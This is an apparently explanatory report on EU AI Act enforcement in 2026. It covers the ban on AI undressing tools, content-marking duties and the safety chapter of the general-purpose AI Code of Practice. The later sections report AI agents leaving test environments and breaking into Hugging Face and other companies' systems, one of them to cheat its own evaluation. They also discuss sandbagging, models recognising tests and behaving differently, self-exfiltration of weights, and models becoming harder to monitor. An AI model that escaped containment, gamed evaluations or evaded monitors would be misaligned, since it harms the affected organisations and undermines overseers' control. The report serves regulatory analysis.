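Suppose a provider launches a tool in January that refuses to edit photographs of people. The provider starts allowing such edits in March to attract more users, and within a day people are making realistic nudes of their neighbours. Both conditions are met, because the result is foreseeable, anyone can reproduce it, and the provider has removed the safeguard.

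The article is better read as requiring the provider to keep its safeguards adequate for as long as it offers the tool, although no court has yet confirmed this. It requires measures to correct observed or reported misuse, which mostly occurs after release. The recitals also call for corrective action when people circumvent safeguards, and suggest that providers running a tool through a platform or web interface follow up cases of misuse. The provider could still object that its tool was lawful when placed on the market, which the Act defines as making a system available in the Union for the first time, and that the March update changed a tool that was already there. But that reading would let a provider launch with strong filters and remove them the next day.

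The Commission published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. It could state explicitly in the final version how the ban applies to updates. Until then, a cautious provider will repeat its tests before each change to the model, prompt, filters or editing functions, and keep the results.

### Who enforces the ban

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the Commission department that also supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office is generally responsible when the same company or group develops both the model and the system built on it. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms such as X, so Grok on X falls within its remit. People can report systems in the AI Office's remit through an online complaint tool, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification'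 apps starts to apply*.

Small undressing sites may be harder to stop than Grok. On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but authorities may struggle to fine anonymous operators outside Europe. Shultz and colleagues recommend imposing duties on the app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars that these operators depend on. The Commission has already asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing apps.

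In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times.

### Telling people what is artificial

Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency duties for chatbots and image generators, however they are used. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. If it had applied in July 2025, the instruction to reply "just like a human" would not have been unlawful by itself, as long as users could still tell that Grok was a machine.

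Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Common methods include adding metadata to the file and hiding a pattern in the pixels. Metadata is easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot. A hidden pattern can survive copying but may disappear after heavy editing.

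The AI Act does not require marking when a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Correcting the colours of a photograph would normally qualify for this exception, but replacing the clothes of a woman in it would not.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* notes. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the extra four months did not apply to the other transparency duties.

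Deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since 2 August. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A private user who posts a fake picture for fun is not a deployer, so they have no such duty. In that case, the provider's hidden mark may be the only sign that the image is artificial.

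The Commission adopted its final guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have also approved a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to show compliance (Reed Smith, *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*). Failing to mark content falls under the Act's general ceiling for fines, while offering a prohibited undressing tool falls under the highest one (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

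### Do bans come too late?

Critics can fairly object that legislators banned this practice only after a scandal. Apps that undress women in photographs had existed since at least 2019, five years before the AI Act became law. The ban took effect eleven months after Grok's images spread across X, and its definition of intimate parts does not cover many of those images. A future feature could humiliate people in a way that no item on the list describes.

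Supporters reply that the ban is still preventive, because it targets the tools before they harm more people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued on the day it took effect that removing images after the harm, or being transparent about them, is "not nearly enough". A narrow definition also helps companies facing fines of up to 7% of turnover know what is forbidden, whereas a vague ban on harmful images could cover art, satire and medical software.

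Article 112 of the Act also requires the Commission to review the list of prohibitions every year, which can reveal gaps before they lead to a scandal. The 2026 review identified the lack of a rule on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to the Portuguese government's summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. But Grok's users had already exposed this gap, and the review mentions the political agreement of 7 May, so legislators had agreed on the ban before the report appeared.

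## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The ban on intimate images deals with a harm legislators already knew about. The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to look for dangers themselves, both before release and while the model is on the market. The Act states these duties in a few paragraphs, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to carry them out. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

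### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 sets duties on documentation, copyright and training content for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires the documentation to include the model's training, testing and evaluation results. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information about its capabilities and limitations for those companies to meet their own duties. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights public, is exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

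Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. Providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

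Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Neither article specifies which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days a provider has to report an incident. The Code fills these gaps in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models have systemic risk.

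### What signing does, and who has signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Until the EU publishes harmonised technical standards, a signatory may rely on the Code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties in that chapter.

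Following the Code does not create a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it does. Articles 53 and 55 reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) expressly denies that adherence is "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code and still broken the law, although it would have to explain why measures it had endorsed as adequate were not enough.

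In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The April version listed 28. Eight of those, none of them a leading model developer, were no longer on the list in September, and one new signatory had been added.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign at all, as Khayat, a lawyer at UGGC Avocats, recounts. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

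A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission expects it to report the measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. The Code is therefore the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The AI Office's first information requests, in August 2026, showed that it expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

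### From the framework to the decision to release

Under the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory developing a model that can write software and carry out long tasks by itself would begin with a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company manages systemic risks from its models. In it, the company defines risk tiers and the safeguards each tier requires, sets the points in development and use at which it will run extra tests, and estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier that any of its models has reached.

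The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model qualifies as having systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

The framework also records who is responsible for systemic risk. In the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient, a board committee oversees the work, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors the risks, and an internal auditor or similar person checks that the whole process is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the division of these roles as the part of the Code's governance rules most in need of clarification and provides a detailed checklist for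 it.

Next, the company identifies the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks from non-consensual intimate images. However, simple undressing apps existed years before today's leading models, so a provider could argue that this risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and therefore not systemic.

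Whatever else it finds, every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
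- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, then gathers evidence. It reviews research and past incidents, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". The tests must use at least state-of-the-art methods and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. For cyber offence, testers must be at least as skilled as realistic attackers at getting the most out of the model, and have the same kinds of tools. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs worse because it detects a test. The Code considers 20 business days an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

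Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which is no more capable than a model already considered safe and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The second is for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but the company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

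The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier for cyber offence might begin when a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The company must add a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model, users can bypass safeguards, and the model may improve after the assessment. It may proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

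Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or admit only vetted users at first. It must also protect the weights from theft. At a minimum, its security must be designed to resist insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. Possible insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights elsewhere. These security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

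Before release, the company sets all this out in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include the evaluation results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. It must contain the system prompt and a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. The company normally submits the report by the release date. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

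### Monitoring, new assessments and outside access

After release, the company must collect evidence of how people use the model and what effects it has. Suitable methods include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report faults, and monitoring public forums and known malicious software. If the company offers its own chatbot or agent built on the model, it must monitor the model there too. It also runs lighter tests at the points set in its framework, for example after a certain time or when more users gain access.

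The company must repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in its report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies, or what it has access to, have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
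- People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have materially improved.

If the company's deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish both the assessment and the report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

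The company must also repeat the assessment for its most capable models on the market and send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It need not do so if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Each updated report must include a log of what changed and why, and reach the AI Office within five business days of approval.

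The company must review the framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. The review must record any departures from the framework since the previous review, with the reasons for them.

Outside evaluators also assess the model after release. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the company must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to its chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. It must also give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards, though it may limit this to fewer evaluators. Without access to that version, an evaluator could not tell whether a model was unable to help with an attack or had only refused.

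The company must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may not train on their tests without permission, or take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct. It also cannot normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. They apply whether the model led to the harm directly or indirectly, and even if the provider only suspects that it is reasonably likely to have done so.

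| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

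A provider has longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, so the deadlines do not depend only on how serious the harm is. The deadline for a breach is probably shorter because a breach can spread to other systems while the provider is still investigating.

The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the provider has done. The root cause analysis can follow later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years. A breach that also exposes personal data may require a separate notice to a data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR. Providers of high-risk systems have their own incident rules under the AI Act.

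### Documentation for every model

The duties described so far apply to a small number of models, but the Code's transparency rules also cover ordinary general-purpose models. These rules rely mainly on a form. According to Freshfields, it covers general information, the model's properties, its distribution and licences, its intended use, the training process and data, and the computing power and energy consumed. A provider may record the same information in another format.

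The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, which are companies that build systems on the model. The model's provider must give downstream providers their items without being asked, but the AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose.

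The provider must update the documentation when relevant information changes, including when it releases a new version of the same model. It must also keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, so an authority investigating an old fault can find out what the provider knew at the time. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to document only the modification.

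The form helps businesses such as the travel agency with the hotel chatbot. If the agency needs more information to understand the model's limitations or meet its own legal duties, the developer must normally provide it within 14 days, though it may protect trade secrets. The public has no similar right. The Code only encourages providers to publish the documentation, and requires public summaries of frameworks and Model Reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

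### Who decides what is safe enough?

The Code comes closer than the AI Act to regulating what a model is inclined to do. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes "misalignment with human intent", disregard for fundamental rights, resistance to having its goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that several of these match the particular problems of agents.

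The required specification must also state which principles the provider intends the model to follow, which take priority and what the model should refuse. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the research institute GovAI, proposes criteria for judging these documents, such as whether they include all significant intended behaviours. The Code does not prescribe the principles, and a provider whose model departs from its specification is in breach only if the departure bears on a systemic risk.

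The Code also sets no maximum level of risk. Providers define their own risk tiers, decide what is acceptable and justify both. Two companies could both follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

Critics object that this leaves regulators checking companies against the companies' own standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that providers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other organisations, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Dutch organisation ALLAI, in its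 analysis *GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomes the external evaluations but sees possible loopholes in them, and describes the drafting process as dominated by industry.

The triggers for a new assessment are open to a similar objection, because the provider judges whether a change is "material". In July 2025, three instructions in Grok's prompt contributed to its extremist answers, but a developer reading them beforehand could have concluded in good faith that they did not require a full assessment. The triggers work best for changes whose effects the provider can predict, such as giving a model new tools.

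The drafters' main argument against fixed tests and limits is that they would soon be out of date. The Code describes the choice of effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and requires providers to keep up with the state of the art, so their duties become stricter as methods improve. The AI Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations supports this argument. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote in an accompanying statement that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced.

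The drafters thought the Code would need a strong regulator to work. They asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, a protected channel for whistleblowers and regular updates to the chapter, for example every two years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

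Evidence on how well signatories comply is limited because the public does not see the full reports that go to the AI Office. Companies describe their own compliance favourably. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety work matched the Code.

Outside assessments are more critical. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework but urges the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also calls on Anthropic to restore its weakened commitments to pause development, and on OpenAI to prevent its leadership from overriding its internal safety advisers. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its index grades companies' general safety practices rather than their compliance with the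 Code. Still, its criticism of Anthropic identifies a real gap in the Code, which forbids signatories to proceed with a model whose risks they consider unacceptable but lets them rewrite the criteria for what is acceptable.

*Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared the changes with the developers' own explanations. It concluded that outsiders could rarely follow the revisions well and that the gaps in disclosure were not random. It criticizes the EU and California for accepting a snapshot of each revised framework. That criticism is too harsh on the Code, which requires a log explaining how and why each version changed. But the AI Office receives that log and the public may not, so only the AI Office may be able to notice that a company has quietly lowered its standards.

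Letting providers set thresholds is reasonable while testing methods are still changing, but only if someone else can challenge the results. The AI Office has had the power to do so since August 2026, and it can use the samples and unredacted reports. Outside auditors could add to this scrutiny. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, which would let outsiders compare companies without requiring every company to make the same choices. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so it should be able to consider such changes by July 2027.

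## The OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to assess the risk of losing control of a model. The European Commission has since questioned both and, according to press reports, is preparing formal investigations. The Commission may first have to show that the AI Act applies to a model whose developer is still testing it.

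### What happened

An agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It did so to cheat on its own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo).

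Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, also involving three companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model had apparently treated the access as within the scope of the test.

OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. In an analysis for Internet Law Review, Zhang Ying (2026) notes that the account described several kinds of misaligned behaviour, including excessive persistence and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended). Zhang also cites safety experts who found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. If so, the company had a warning about two months before it disclosed the break-in.

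Also in May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act required about this incident.

### The AI Office's powers

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to take a series of increasingly severe enforcement steps.

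The AI Office's mildest power is to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Refusing to answer can itself lead to a fine, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), and so can an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Officials may also question a company's staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

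If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

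Under the same article, the Commission can also have a provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also aims to end the use of copies already supplied. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the two have much the same effect, because the developer can switch off access. If people have already downloaded the weights, a full recall is practically impossible.

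Finally, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. It does not have to try every milder step first, but it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers concern models, but an agent is usually an AI system, which combines a model with tools, instructions and permissions. The AI Omnibus generally made the AI Office responsible for supervising systems, such as OpenAI's own agents, that are built by the same company or group as the underlying model. One authority can therefore examine both a model's behaviour and the access its developer gave it. The European Commission already considers autonomy and tool use relevant to whether a model poses systemic risk, although it describes its views on agents as preliminary. The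 Omnibus does not settle whether the Act applies to an agent that its developer uses only in internal tests.

### From information requests to possible proceedings

By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both informed EU officials about the incidents. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests under the Act, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

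The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, on how they secured their models, whether they allowed independent testing, and how they monitored models after release. One topic was whether models ran in environments they could not escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

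In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for more detail about the break-ins, because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. It also asked whether the break-ins had affected organisations based in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the investigation public on 14 October.

According to Uuk, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

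On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had not announced proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

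The Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins could be harder to fine because they happened before 2 August, when the Act's article on fines for model providers began to apply. A trade association for small technology firms called this "an uncomfortable coincidence", Tech Policy Press reported. The duties already applied, but a company could object to a fine for conduct that predates the power to impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a flawed risk assessment that a company had not corrected. Its questions about what the companies have changed since the incidents would help it find such a failure.

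### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The companies can rely on two provisions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a developer places the model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Zhang adds that the duties fall on a "provider", and that a company becomes one by placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duties never apply to a model that its developer uses only internally.

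Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's definitions support him on this point, because putting a system into service means supplying it to be used for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to escape.

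The Commission, by contrast, told Tech Policy Press that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, that lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, and it can learn this long before release. These rules would make little sense if the Act ignored what a developer did before release.

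An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

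The official's position is easier to defend politically than legally, because the Act's duties on models depend on whether a company supplies a model in the EU, not on whether damage occurs there. A non-binding recital in the Act gives the position some support. It exempts purely internal uses of a company's own model if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but a break-in that exposes Europeans' personal data does affect their rights.

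The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data and check the system's compliance. An agent's accidental escape fits this definition poorly, even if the agent ends up in a real company's systems.

Scannell's reading is hard to refute for a company with no model on the EU market. But OpenAI and Anthropic already offer models with systemic risk in the EU and have continuing duties for them. An escape during testing is evidence of how well a company controls its models. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can also require a new assessment of the models already on sale. The Commission could therefore examine whether each company reassessed and secured its released models afterwards,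 without pursuing the test itself. That case would be narrower than punishing the break-ins, but it could succeed even if the exemption covered them.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. A company may report an incident as a precaution, so the notification doesn't mean OpenAI accepts that the Act applies. The Commission's view is that OpenAI should also have reported the May incident, which commits the Commission to the position that the reporting duty covers tests.

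A decision against either company would probably have to settle four points:

- **Whether the models were already on the EU market.** The exemption ends with release. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, as the company's flagship. If European customers could already use it, the exemption would not cover a later test of it.
- **What "development" means in Article 55.** It could impose duties while a developer is still building a model, or only require the developer to account for risks from that period once it releases the model.
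- **Whether harm in the EU is enough.** If it is, a company that has never offered a model in Europe could fall under the Act because of an accident.
- **How much a company must do to prevent an escape.** Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether an AI company can simply say that it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Since the AI Act allows fines for negligence, the second approach fits it better.

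The Commission's broad reading would reduce the freedom to experiment that the exemption protects, but only for the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. The narrow reading would leave the most capable models outside the Act during the months when their developers know least about them. Zhang notes that an Illinois law on AI safety explicitly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in such state laws still depend on deployment. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice may have to decide which reading of the Act is correct.

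### Two reporting deadlines

When an agent breaks into a European database, its developer and the organisation whose data it reached can each face a separate deadline. Suppose an agent that a large developer is testing copies customer records from the travel agency that has the hotel chatbot.

| | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The model's provider | The controller of the data, here the travel agency |
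| Who receives the report | The AI Office | The data protection authority |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; five days under the Code for a serious cybersecurity breach | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours |
| What starts the deadline | The provider learns that its model was, or probably was, involved | The agency becomes aware of a personal data breach |
| When no report is necessary | The incident is not serious | The breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk |

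If the developer discovers the intrusion on Monday, it has until Saturday to tell the AI Office. The agency may notice nothing until the developer calls on Thursday, and would then have until Sunday to make its own report, so the shorter deadline can end later. Neither Article 55 nor the GDPR's rules on breaches expressly require the developer to warn the agency, so the agency's customers may depend on the developer choosing to do so.

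The dispute over testing affects only the developer's deadline. If the exemption covers the escape, the developer does not have to report it to the AI Office, but the agency must still notify its data protection authority. The developer may also have duties under the GDPR if it keeps the copied records in its test logs. The Code requires it to keep records of a serious incident, but it can usually explain what happened without keeping customers' names and addresses.

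### Harder to monitor

A developer that cannot guarantee how an agent will behave can still stop it before it does harm, if a monitor notices the problem in time. Developers typically use one advanced model to monitor another. The monitoring model reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls how well monitors can catch problems in a particular system its "monitorability". On 2 December 2026, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

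This explains why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about monitoring. If a company responds to the summer's incidents by monitoring its agents more closely, this may work on current models but fail on their successors. Reasoning text also helps investigators establish what happened in an incident. If the text no longer reflects how a model reached its decision, the AI Office loses some of this evidence, and the access to chains of thought that the Code gives outside evaluators becomes less useful.

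According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers its evaluators expect and behave differently in daily use.

Good test results are weaker evidence of compliance when an agent can recognise that it is being tested. If an agent completes a thousand simulated office tasks without trying to leave its environment, but recognised most of them as tests, the result mainly shows how it behaves when it recognises a test. An attempt to leave would still show that the agent can behave this way. The AI Office therefore has reason to treat a poor result as a warning and a good one as incomplete evidence.

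A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. A provider can check for a change by comparing runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a possible test with runs in which it does not. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and the comparison becomes less reliable as the reasoning text becomes less informative. Google's incident suggests that models can also mistake a real company's systems for part of an exercise. An agent that does so may cause damage that it would otherwise avoid.

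Providers can make their tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or implausible tool responses can show a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs agents that search for misbehaviour. Evidence from real use is especially valuable because the model has less reason to treat the situation as a test, but any harm that occurs is also real.

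The Code's minimum of five random samples from each test is too small to show how often a model recognised the test. The AI Office can use an information request to obtain more transcripts and to ask how the provider looked for signs of recognition and whether the model behaved differently when the provider found them.

### Who can check the companies' claims?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to Stan. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in the office's safety unit. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission is expanding the office by 38 people. According to Mätzler, the Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

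A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, in response to a question about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, agrees that the EU has the legal powers, but told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

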